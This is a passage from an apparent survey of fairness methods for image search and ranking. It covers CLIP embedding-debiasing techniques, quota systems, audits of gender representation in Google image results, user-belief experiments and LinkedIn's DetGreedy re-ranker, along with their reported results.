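
To keep the number of candidates small, their system stores images separately for each combination of attribute values, of which the bus driver example has 54. For each query, it fetches only as many images from each combination as the quotas could allow. If the page must show three women, two Hispanic people and two people under 30, it needs at most two young Hispanic women. The system finds these candidates by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket, so it doesn't have to compare the query with every image.

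In tests on FairFace with three attributes, this system found a valid page for every query. A simpler method, which searched by each attribute separately and then looked for images that appeared in all the searches, succeeded for about 40% of queries. Another, which assumed that the attributes were unrelated, succeeded for about 20%. The system was also three to four times faster than comparing the query with every relevant image.

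Every test query had at least one valid answer, so the results do not show how often real quotas would be impossible to meet. For the CelebA face photographs, On and colleagues chose up to five of the 40 attributes at random, so those tests measure speed and success more than fairness to any real group.

Because the quotas apply to each attribute separately, a page can meet all of them and still leave out a combination such as Black women. An operator could instead set a quota for every combination. This would be easier to compute than separate quotas, which fix the totals for each attribute but leave the combinations free. Each image belongs to exactly one combination, so the system could use the one-attribute method. But the operator would have to justify a target for each of the 54 combinations, and a page of eight images could include at most eight of them.

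Exact quotas can implement equal or proportional representation. They could also implement equal opportunity if the operator knew the mix of people among the relevant images for each query, but the system cannot determine that mix. Quotas alone do not provide equalised odds.

### Error rates when the query names a group

All of these methods are for neutral queries. If someone searches for "a woman driving", a page of results that is half men is wrong. For such searches, *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the system finds the right image equally often for each group.

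Lazzaro and colleagues use photographs from MS-COCO, where each caption is a query with one correct image. They assign each query the group of the person in that image, then measure for each group how often the correct image is among the top k results. This is a true positive rate averaged over queries, so a difference between groups violates equal opportunity. False positive rates would add little, as in any large pool of images. They do not claim to measure equalised odds, and they stress that fairness measures for classification cannot transfer directly to a ranking.

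The gender captions usually say whether the person is a man or a woman. The researchers built pools of 3,000 images in which 30%, 50% or 70% showed men, and ran 250 queries for each gender. They repeated this with three random samples. The table shows approximate rates for the top five, calculated from the average accuracy and the gap.

| Model and pool | Queries about women | Queries about men |
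|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 50% men | 55% | 51% |
| CLIP, 70% men | 59% | 48% |
| BLIP-2, 70% men | 86% | 76% |

BLIP-2, another vision-language model, is much more accurate than CLIP on this task. In the pool with 70% men, both models found the correct image more often for women, although women were the minority.

Lazzaro and colleagues give two reasons. The models respond more strongly to words that indicate a woman, and a pool with fewer women contains fewer images that could be mistaken for the right one. The pool might contain only two other photographs that match "a woman riding a horse", but many more that match "a man riding a horse". With the same pool, however, the share of results that matched the gender in the query was higher for queries about men, by 15 percentage points with CLIP. A skewed pool can therefore reduce how often a group appears while making individual members of that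 group easier to find.

Results for skin tone were different. Most of these captions do not mention it, so the model has to find the right person from the rest of the description. In a balanced pool of 975 images, CLIP ranked the correct image first for about 46% of queries about light-skinned people and 36% of queries about dark-skinned people. It ranked the correct image in the top five for about 73% and 65%, respectively. BLIP-2 had a smaller top-five gap of 3.7 points, with an overall accuracy of 90%. Since both groups had equal numbers of images, an imbalance in the pool cannot explain these differences.

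Some of the apparent errors may be harmless, because the test counts only one image as correct even if another fits the caption just as well. A model can also have a small gap and still retrieve images poorly. A version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to be fair across races had a gap of only 1.1 points for the top result, but it ranked the correct image first for 18% of queries, compared with 41% for ordinary CLIP.

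Group-specific thresholds were designed to correct disparities like this skin-tone gap. An operator could add a small bonus to the similarity score of every image of a dark-skinned person and increase it until the correct image reached the top five equally often for both groups. Lazzaro and colleagues did not try this. The bonus would require a skin-tone label for every image in the pool and would push some correct images of light-skinned people out of the top five. Like any group-specific threshold, it could not help the model distinguish one dark-skinned person from another.

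## Experiments that change embeddings or generated output

Adding the same bonus to the score of every image of a dark-skinned person doesn't change the order of those images relative to one another. Editing the embeddings can change each image's similarity to the query by a different amount, so it can also reorder images within a group, which may improve or worsen the results. Since 2021, researchers have published many such edits for CLIP and similar models, which they often call post-processing.

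### Why researchers call embedding edits post-processing

Wang and colleagues class CLIP-clip as post-processing, along with Hardt and colleagues' method, because both correct a finished model. Ali and colleagues use the term in the same way for fair PCA. The term is reasonable because an embedding is one of the model's outputs, but the methods differ. Hardt and colleagues start from a score and group membership, and use true outcomes to equalize error rates. Embedding edits happen before any score exists and usually don't use true outcomes, and the same edited embeddings may be used for search, classification and image generation.

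The two approaches also lead towards different kinds of fairness. Gender-blind embeddings lead to demographic parity, whereas equalised odds only requires decisions to be unrelated to gender among images with the same true answer. In the earlier pool, 80 of the 700 images of men (11%) and 20 of the 300 images of women (7%) are relevant to "engineer". A perfectly accurate score would satisfy equalised odds but be higher for men on average, so removing all information about gender would make it less accurate.

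*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested this difference on medical predictions, such as whether a patient has oedema. One version of the method removed information about sex across all patients, and another removed it only among patients with the same diagnosis. The second version was more accurate and had smaller equalised odds gaps but larger demographic parity gaps. The equalised odds comparison depended on the threshold, since an extreme threshold can close any gap by giving everyone the same label.

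### CLIP-clip and debiasing prompts

CLIP-clip estimates the mutual information between each number in the embedding and gender, which measures how much information that number carries about the gender of the person shown. It then deletes the 100 numbers with the highest estimates, about a fifth of the total, from both image and text embeddings. The method requires images with gender labels but no training. On Flickr30K, the average gender gap in the top ten results fell from 0.359 to 0.295, and Recall@10 fell from 93.6% to 91.3%.

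In 2022, Berg and others published a method that learns a debiasing prompt. As Ali and colleagues describe it, the method adds a few trainable embeddings to queries such as "a photo of a smart person". A second model predicts each pictured person's gender from the similarity scores, and training adjusts the added embeddings until those predictions fail. A separate training objective keeps images matched to their captions. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* retested the prompts on Flickr30K and found that skew fell from 0.172 to 0.150 with one version of CLIP but rose from 0.188 to 0.203 with another.

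### BendVLM: a new correction for each query

CLIP-clip makes the same edit whatever the query. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, argue that this is too crude, because the difference between "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" may not point in the same direction as the difference between "a baby boy" and "a baby girl". Their method works out a new correction for each query:

1. A language model rewrites "a picture of a nurse" as "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse".
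2. The system subtracts the original query's embedding from each of these to find the gender directions, then removes those directions from the query's embedding.
3. From a reference collection with gender labels, it picks the 100 images of men and the 100 images of women most similar to the edited query.
4. It changes the query's embedding as little as possible so that its average similarity to the two sets is equal.

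For two groups, the last step has a simple formula. If z is the embedding after step 2, and d is the average embedding of the 100 men minus that of the 100 women, the new embedding is

z − (d · z / d · d) d

rescaled to length 1. Only the query's embedding changes, so an operator can keep the stored image embeddings. The images in the candidate pool need no labels.

The equality in step 4 holds exactly, but only for the reference images. If those images fit the query, the equality resembles one half of the balance condition that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, where people who repay their loans have the same average score in both groups. Equal averages do not guarantee equal opportunity. If half the relevant images of men score 0.20 and half score 0.40, while all the relevant images of women score 0.30, a cutoff of 0.35 returns half of the relevant images of men and none of the relevant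 images of women.

Gerych and colleagues searched face photographs for words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist", retrieving 500 images per search. With the larger of two CLIP models on FairFace, the most over-represented gender appeared at about 1.35 times its share of the dataset before the correction and 1.09 times after. For race, the figure fell from 2.2 to 1.6. In searches by hair colour on CelebA, the correction also raised CLIP's accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

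When the researchers corrected hair-colour searches on FairFace for gender, however, their two measures of racial skew rose by 38% and 25%. They avoided the increase by skipping the removal of gender directions and only balancing against reference images.

### Removing a whole subspace

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* helps to explain why deleting individual numbers from an embedding has a limited effect. The researchers tested a successor to CLIP-clip that takes the 100 of 512 numbers that reveal most about gender and replaces them with neutral values. A simple classifier still identified gender correctly 94.0% of the time after the edit, compared with 94.7% before. Of those 100 numbers, 37 were also among the 100 that revealed most about race, so an edit for one attribute is likely to disturb the other.

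Their alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing, removes directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in an embedding. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from labelled images, removes the direction the classifier relied on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. It then adds the same neutral value to every embedding along the removed directions, which keeps the embeddings within the model's usual range without separating the groups again.

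If the process continues until the classifier does no better than chance, a linear classifier can no longer recover the attribute, although a more complex one might. The researchers stopped after five directions to protect accuracy, and the classifier could still identify gender 67.7% of the time.

The table shows the results on Flickr30K. XVLM is another vision-language model.

| Model | Skew in the top 100, before and after | Recall@1, before and after |
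|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 version | 0.172 and 0.070 | 58.9% and 59.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 0.188 and 0.118 | 57.2% and 57.0% |
| XVLM | 0.236 and 0.186 | 80.8% and 79.1% |

Skew fell in every case with little loss of recall, but it varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.12 after the edit. Fairness improved less in classification. On FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 occupations, the average demographic parity gap for the ViT-B/32 version fell from 11.6 to 9.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%.

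### A closed-form edit without labels

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no labelled images or training. A language model writes several versions of the query for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". The method averages the embeddings of each group's versions, and the differences between these averages define an attribute subspace. It then splits every image and text embedding into a part inside this subspace, with length a, and a part perpendicular to it, with length b. Each embedding has length 1, so a² + b² = 1.

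Removing the inside part completely would make the embedding equally similar to the prompts for every group, but would move it furthest from the original. The method keeps a length α of the inside part, chosen so that

α / a = (1 − αa − b√(1 − α²)) / (1 − b)

The left side is the share of group information that remains. The right side is the loss of similarity to the original embedding, as a share of the loss from complete removal. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, α is 0.24 and both sides equal 40%. The new embedding has a similarity of 0.92 to the original, compared with 0.80 after complete removal.

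Lian and colleagues prove that no other embedding contains less group information, as they measure it, while staying at least as close to the original. They also prove a limit on how far the similarity between an image and a text can change, but the limit is loose for search. Even if a is only 0.1 for both embeddings, their similarity could change by up to 0.12, 12 times the average gap between men and women in the CelebA search for "a smart person". They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee Recall@K.

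In their experiments, recall held up well anyway:

| Method | Skew, Flickr30K | Recall@5, Flickr30K | Skew, MS-COCO | Recall@5, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Closed-form edit | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

The groups are men and women on Flickr30K, and combinations of gender and skin tone on MS-COCO. CLIP-clip reduced skew slightly more on both datasets, but the newer method loses less recall and needs no labels.

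### Where equalised odds appears

Lian and colleagues also tested zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class description it matches best, without training for that task. On CelebA, they used two classes, blond and not blond, and grouped people by combinations of gender and age. They compared how often CLIP labelled each group correctly in each class and called the differences violations of equal opportunity. With two classes, equal opportunity in this sense amounts to equalised odds, because the share of non-blond people whom CLIP labels correctly is 1 minus the false positive rate for "blond".

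The edit changed these gaps much less than it changed skew. The largest gap between groups, averaged over the two classes, fell from 25.1 to 23.6 percentage points. On FACET, the average gap between men and women fell from 8.9 to 8.3 points, and the gap for the worst occupation fell from 49.8 to 47.5. The F1 score rose on CelebA and barely changed on FACET.

For search, the same researchers tested demographic parity instead of comparing error rates. Their skew measure compares the top 1,000 images with the whole collection. Classification tests have a recorded true answer for each photograph, but the search datasets record only one matching photograph per caption, not every relevant image from each group. Equalised odds can therefore be applied to vision-language models used as classifiers, but researchers use another standard when the same models rank images. Progress on one standard is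 weak evidence of progress on the other. The closed-form edit cut skew on Flickr30K by 42% but the average error-rate gap on CelebA by only 6%.

Other classification studies use equalised odds by name. In *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision* (2025), CLIP compares photographs of the retina with the sentences "This image contains glaucoma" and "This image does not contain glaucoma". The researchers add the largest gap in true positive rates to the largest gap in false positive rates, so their figures can't be compared with those from studies that use only the larger of the two. Small improvements may also be noise. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-ran FairCLIP, a fine-tuning method with the same name as the 2022 work on face searches. The method lowered the equalised odds difference for gender, ethnicity and language with one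 large model, but the standard deviations were often larger than the improvements.

A gap close to zero on one dataset may not stay that small on another. *FairerCLIP* (2024) trained a correction on CelebA, using group labels predicted by CLIP, and reduced the equal opportunity gap to less than 0.01 percentage points. When Lian and colleagues tested the same method on their hair-colour task, the average gap was 24.0 points, compared with 25.1 for unmodified CLIP. They attribute the method's poor results on more varied photographs to training on face datasets such as FairFace, but that does not explain its weak result on CelebA, which also consists of faces. The two evaluations also used different tasks and groups.

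*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) measured more than 100 versions of CLIP under three definitions of group fairness. On CelebA, all of them were far from the best trade-off the researchers estimated was possible. On FairFace, the more accurate versions were less fair.

### The missing test of group thresholds

Group-specific thresholds are an obvious remedy to try for gaps this large. CLIP's score for "blond" could be an image's similarity to the blond description minus its similarity to the other description. CLIP normally labels an image "blond" when this score is above zero. An operator could instead use labelled photographs to pick a different cut-off for each group, and Hardt and colleagues' method would apply unchanged.

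No published study appears to have done this with a vision-language model's own classification scores. Chen and colleagues came close on CelebA, but they used CLIP to estimate group and outcome probabilities. The nearest tool is *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an open-source toolkit for binary classifiers, including image and text classifiers. Defrance and colleagues explain that it moves the decision boundary separately for each group, and uses a predicted group when the real one is unknown. It can enforce any fairness measure built from each group's counts of correct and incorrect decisions. It chooses the boundaries on validation data, which avoids the problem of image models that make almost no errors on their training set.

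CLIP's F1 score on this task is only 54%, so equalising the error rates might make decisions worse for some groups. Group thresholds would also need a fixed list of classes with labelled examples, which a search engine that accepts any query does not have.

### Debiasing only when the query needs it

A correction that helps with "doctor" can worsen other results by removing information the task needs, a problem called over-debiasing. With CLIP-clip, increasing the number of deleted embedding dimensions from 100 to 400 reduced Recall@10 on MS-COCO from 86.0% to 34.2%, because the deleted dimensions also carried information about other image content.

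*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides for each query whether to debias. The system finds the image that best matches the query, then measures that image's similarity to a list of prompts about demographic groups. It debiases if the image's similarity to the query exceeds its average similarity to the group prompts by less than 0.02. For example, if the best image for "doctor" has a similarity of 0.30 to the query and an average of 0.29 to the group prompts, the difference is 0.01 and the system debiases. If the figures for "bridge" are 0.30 and 0.15, it does not.

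The system then adjusts CLIP's text encoder for a few training steps, answers the query and restores the original weights. Strictly speaking, this is retraining for a single search and not post-processing. Each candidate image has a reward, which depends on how well it matches the query according to a fixed copy of CLIP. When debiasing is on, the system subtracts a multiple of

Σ α_c (p_c − 1/C)

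where C is the number of groups, α_c is the estimated degree to which the image belongs to group c, and p_c is that group's estimated share of the candidates. If 70% of the candidates are men, this sum is 0.2 for an image that clearly shows a man and −0.2 for one that clearly shows a woman. The target is therefore equal representation. The estimates come from a separate set of images with group labels, and nothing guarantees that the final results will be balanced.

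Using labelled images from UTKFace, the method reduced gender skew from 0.114 to 0.051 on that dataset and from 0.478 to 0.053 on FACET. Age skew on FACET hardly changed (0.744 to 0.742), possibly because faces in those photographs are often small or partly hidden. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects and animals, rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. Most of that gain came from using a larger CLIP model to calculate the rewards. With a reward model of the same size, accuracy was 68.7%.

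A test on age provides the clearest evidence for debiasing selectively. Debiasing every query reduced skew to 0.149 but left ImageNet accuracy at 54.0%, while selective debiasing gave almost the same skew (0.151) with 70.4% accuracy.

Han and colleagues found that debiasing switched on for more than 99% of queries about people in UTKFace and FACET, and for 0.1% of ImageNet queries. These two kinds of query are easy to separate, and the failures the researchers show are photographs dominated by objects or scenery. The method is also slow. In their test, an ordinary CLIP search took 4.5 milliseconds, while a search with the method took 111 when debiasing stayed off and 467 when it switched on.

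### When the query names a group

Removing gender from a query such as "a male nurse" makes the results wrong. Gerych and colleagues assume that queries do not name a group, and suggest using a language model or a list of gendered words to filter out those that do. Han and colleagues' check would probably not exclude these queries, because the best match for "a male nurse" is likely to resemble the prompts about men, and that resemblance turns debiasing on.

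This kind of error is easy to count in image generators because each prompt either names a gender or does not. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested several edits on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, using prompts about 83 occupations. Another model classified the gender of the person in each image.

| Edit | Wrong gender when the prompt names one | Average share of the more common gender when it does not |
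|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 2.1% | 82.1% |
| Debiasing prompt | 42.5% | 82.8% |
| DeAR | 44.6% | 99.9% |
| Subspace Projection Debiasing | 0.8% | 78.7% |

DeAR trains a small network to correct the embeddings. With this edit, the error rates for male and female prompts differed by 89 percentage points, so the generator must have produced the same gender nearly every time, whatever the prompt asked for. The debiasing prompt was almost as harmful and did not make the images from neutral prompts more balanced. Even with the best edit, about eight in ten images showed the more common gender.

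Lian and colleagues obtained a similar result with an older version of Stable Diffusion. The average share of the more common gender across 34 occupations fell from about 84% to 78%. For the five most imbalanced occupations, where people checked the images, it fell from about 91% to 70%. Among prompts that name a gender, the ones the models followed least well produced the right gender in 75.4% of images before the edit and 74.6% after it. With an earlier method that removes the group directions completely, the share was 53.4%. But the average CLIP score for the match between image and prompt fell from 32.8 to 24.2 after the edit.

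### FairImagen and image generation

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) also describe their method, FairImagen, as post-processing, although it acts before the image is generated. Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into embeddings and then generates an image from them. FairImagen edits the embeddings between these two steps, so neither part of the model needs retraining.

The edit uses fair PCA to find a smaller set of directions that preserves as much of the prompts' variation as possible while hiding differences between groups. This requires only a small set of labelled prompts, such as "a lady playing computer", and no labelled images. To handle several attributes at once, the researchers treat each combination, such as Asian women, as a separate group.

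In image generation, unlike in search, a neutral embedding may produce a person of ambiguous gender every time, when the aim is a mixture of men and women. Fu and colleagues therefore add a random amount of the group direction back to each embedding so that individual images differ.

They tune the method on 20 occupations and test it on 100 others, generating 12 images for each. With k groups and pᵢ as the share of images showing group i, the fairness score is

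1 − Σ |pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

Nine men and three women would score 0.5, while six of each would score 1. Like equal representation in search, this score does not account for error rates. Fu and colleagues report that FairImagen was fairer than earlier methods of its kind, but moderately reduced image quality and how well the images matched the prompts. As an upper bound for fairness, they use a simpler method that has a separate prompt for each group and generates an equal number of images from each prompt, much like running one search per group.

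Editing embeddings can also affect the text a model generates about an image. Gerych and colleagues chose 20 photographs for which a captioning model had generated harmful captions and applied BendVLM. By their own judgement, six captions became less harmful, three became more harmful and 11 stayed about the same.

### Balanced retrieval and generated answers

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) used a text-only experiment to test whether balancing the search results also balances the answer. The collection contains 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from 48 fields, half of them about women. For each question, such as who the most influential people in a field are, the system retrieved five biographies, and gpt-4o-mini named up to five people, citing a biography for each.

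Tikoo compared four ways of ranking the biographies, with 80 trials of each. "Standard" sorts by relevance, and "stochastic" adds randomness. "Forced exposure" is meant to give women about half of the five places. "Representative stochastic" tracks women's share of exposure as it fills the list and adjusts their chances of selection to bring that share to 50%.

| Ranking | Women's share of exposure in the search results | Women's share of cited biographies | People cited correctly from the retrieved text |
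|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Women's share of the answers was close to their share of the search results, though slightly higher each time. The experiment's design explains much of this match, because the model was told to name only people from the retrieved text and had only five biographies to choose from. A chatbot that can also use what it learned in training might follow the search results less closely.

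Forced exposure gave women well under half the exposure because it counts places and ignores their order. With the logarithmic weights from the engineer example, two women in the last two of five places would get 28% of the exposure. Forced exposure still more than doubled women's share of the answers without making citations less accurate. The fully balanced ranking came with a much larger loss, which Tikoo attributes to promoting less relevant biographies.

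## Studies of search products and their users

Rebalancing a page of results helps people only if it changes what viewers think or do. A viewer may change their idea of who does a job, or a recruiter may hire someone else. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly for gender. Participants in the image search studies usually see Google's own results or pages whose mix of men and women the researchers chose, so the evidence concerns balanced pages in general more than any one debiasing method.

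### How far image search departs from the workforce

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson collected Google's top 100 images for a range of occupations in July 2013. For 45 of these occupations, they compared the share of women in the images with US labour statistics. Kong and colleagues later used these 45 occupations as a benchmark.

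Google's image results were closer to actual employment figures than the reputation of Kay and colleagues' study suggests. In an occupation where half the workers are women, about 45% of the images would show women (95% confidence interval: 39% to 48%). The study also found some evidence that the images exaggerated stereotypes, making jobs done mostly by men look even more male, though the result was not quite statistically significant. This exaggeration adds to the underrepresentation of women in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancels it out in female-dominated ones.

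The best-known example is "CEO". *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the University of Washington's announcement of the study, reports that women made up 11% of the people in the results and 27% of US chief executives. Later accounts differ slightly, with Oesterling and colleagues giving 10% and 28%. But "CEO" was one of the worst cases. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineers and pharmacists, women's share of the images was within five percentage points of their share of the jobs. Women were over-represented among telemarketers, with 64% of the images and 50% of the jobs.

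*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), a much larger audit, found a similar average gap. The researchers collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles in August 2020, and paid 6,392 people to label the faces. For the 685 occupations they could match with official US statistics, the average share of men was about 57.5% in the images and 54% in the workforce.

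Other audits search for words such as "person", which have no workforce to compare the results with. Oesterling and colleagues cite one in which Bing usually returned twice as many men as women for "person". Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google for the same word in the main language of each of 37 countries, and three months later in 52. About 90% of the people shown were men in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in the results, with a correlation of 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. However, among the 30 countries in both rounds, the correlation between the earlier and later results was only 0.60, so a single round is weak evidence for judging a search engine in any one country.

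### What viewers come to believe

Kay and colleagues also tested whether the mix of people in the results changes what viewers believe. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they saw eight images for the same occupation, with a mix of men and women that the researchers had chosen, and estimated again. The researchers fitted this equation to the answers, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

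new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the images

Writers often summarise the result as a shift of 7%. In the equation, replacing a page of men with a page of women raises the average estimate by 7 percentage points. A more realistic change, raising women's share of the "CEO" results from 11% to 27%, would move the estimate by about 1 point, and raising it to 50% would move it by about 3. Participants' original estimates, which were already fairly accurate, influenced their later answers far more than the search results did. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated exposure could add up over the years, as some researchers believe they do with television, but their experiment measured only the immediate effect.

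People who know nothing about a job are easier to influence. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans pages of pictures of people in obscure occupations, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Some pages showed nine men for every woman, and others showed equal numbers. Participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to have the job in about 39% of cases before seeing a balanced page and in 58% afterwards. The male-dominated pages had little effect on their answers because most participants already assumed that these were men's jobs.

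Participants then chose between a man and a woman for a job in the profession. They picked the woman in about 39% of cases after seeing a male-dominated page and about 64% after a balanced one, which is a large effect for a single page of pictures. But the decision was hypothetical, it came straight after the pictures, and participants had almost nothing else to go on. An employer hiring an engineer already has an idea of what engineers are like and has the applicants' records.

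Guilbeault and colleagues used real searches for more familiar jobs. They had 423 people look up occupations on Google and collect either pictures or text from news articles, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the group that collected pictures than in either of the other groups. For "model", the average rating was twice as far towards women after pictures as after text. The experiment shows that pictures influence beliefs more than news text does, but not how much a balanced page of pictures would help, since no participant saw one.

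### Distortions that equal numbers leave in place

A page with ten men and ten women can still present them very differently. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of Google's pictures of female construction workers showed models in sexualised poses. They asked people to rate the top eight images of each gender for every occupation. Images of the gender that dominates an occupation scored higher for looking professional, competent and trustworthy, and lower for looking inappropriate. The raters' prejudices may explain part of the difference. But if the pictures really are worse, a method that adds more women to the page for "construction worker" will also add more of these pictures.

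Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men in images from Google, Wikipedia and several other sources, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. The gap was larger for better-paid and more prestigious occupations.

In an experiment with 459 people, those who had just found a picture of a woman doing a job estimated the average age in that occupation to be 1.75 years lower than a control group did. Those who had found a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. Adding women to the results could therefore make viewers think the people in an occupation are younger, which may not help older women who work in it.

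The age gap also appeared when the researchers searched for "female doctor" and "male doctor" separately. Ali and colleagues' method runs one search per group, so it would probably keep the age gap while equalising the numbers of men and women. An operator could balance age as well, but only with an age label for every image. The researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering, according to Stanford University (2025), where one of them works.

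User ratings are unlikely to correct these problems. Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one of eight images for a business presentation. People tended to choose images of the gender that dominates the occupation, even after the researchers controlled for how professional the pictures looked. Participants also gave higher ratings to whole pages that matched the stereotype. A search engine that tunes its results to ratings or clicks may therefore show increasingly stereotyped pages. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results, so complaints may not reveal the problem.

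### LinkedIn's re-ranker

The best-documented use of post-processing in a search product is the re-ranker that Geyik and colleagues built for LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to find job candidates. For each search, the system finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and uses the shares of men and women among them as targets for the ranking.

The algorithm, DetGreedy, then fills the list from the top. If a group's target share is p, the first k places should include at least pk of its members, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. At each place, the algorithm does one of two things:

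- If any group would fall below its minimum, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position.
- Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the qualified candidates are women, and every man has a higher score than every woman. Ranking by score would put only men in the first five places. DetGreedy puts men in the first two. The third place must go to a woman, because 40% of three is 1.2, which rounds down to a minimum of one. The minimum is still one at the fourth place, which goes to a man, and rises to two at the fifth, which goes to a woman. Women get 40% of the places but only 30% of the exposure under the logarithmic position weights that Singh and Joachims use. The rule prevents a group from being pushed to the bottom of the list, but it still lets the group with higher scores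 go first whenever the rounding allows.

With two or three groups, DetGreedy always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates. With four or more groups, it can fail, so Geyik and colleagues also designed a version that can move candidates it has already placed and provably never fails. LinkedIn used DetGreedy because it was simple and kept high-scoring candidates near the top.

The researchers chose post-processing partly because LinkedIn changes its ranking models often, and a separate re-ranker works with any of them. The company also applies other rules after the model has scored everyone, such as removing people who already work with the recruiter, and these can upset the balance in the model's ranking. Correcting the list after applying these rules avoids this problem.

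In 2018, LinkedIn tested the re-ranker for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received the new rankings.

| Measure | Ranking by score | With the re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | No significant change |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | – | No significant change |

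Skew is the same logarithmic measure as in the image experiments, but here it is calculated relative to the target share. Before the change, the worse-represented gender typically had about 23% fewer places than its target. Afterwards, it had about 1% fewer. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranker to all Recruiter users.

The test shows that a company can make a large product's rankings much more representative without losing business. It gives little evidence about whether women gained, because Geyik and colleagues report the total number of messages but not how many went to women, and they do not report hires. The totals would look the same if recruiters had scrolled past the additional women and contacted the same men as before.

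### Whether fairer rankings change who gets hired

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, directly tested how DetGreedy affects the choice of candidates. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom. They replaced the workers' names but kept their ratings and the number of tasks they had completed. They asked 1,079 people to play the employer and pick four workers, in order of preference, for moving, event staffing and shopping.

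Each participant saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, in random order or in a fair order, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. (With the same target of 42% women, the algorithm as Geyik and colleagues describe it would have put them lower, at third, fifth and eighth, on the list where they had the lowest scores.) The table shows the percentage of chosen workers who were women.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | First choice: random order | First choice: fair order | All four choices: TaskRabbit order | All four choices: random order | All four choices: fair order |
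|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order made a woman much more likely to be the first choice, which matters most when an employer hires one person. The effect was smaller across all four choices, where women gained 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. In most cases, random order produced a good part of the improvement, so some of the benefit came from dropping TaskRabbit's ranking. The researchers also picked lists on which women ranked low, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary list.

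The effect of the fair order varied greatly with how the women's records compared with the men's. It raised women's share of the four choices for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6% on the list where men and women had similar records, but only from 16.5% to 18.4% on the list where the men had completed far more tasks. On the remaining list, the women had better records than most of the men, and participants chose them often in any order. Their share for event staffing fell slightly with the fair order, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

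Sühr and colleagues repeated the experiment with every worker's gender swapped to separate the effect of gender from that of the workers' records. On the list with very unequal records, the three workers with less experience were now men. In the fair order, participants gave these men 23.3% of the places for moving jobs, compared with 18.4% for women with identical records in identical positions. The re-ranking could not remove this preference because it changes only where people appear on the list. In event staffing, participants preferred women, and across the three lists women did better than men in the same position.

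The chooser's bias reduced the gain here but did not cancel it. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues showed people lists of candidates with different proportions of men and women and asked whom they would recommend. Balancing the lists corrected the bias for some professions but had no effect for others, where people persistently preferred one gender.

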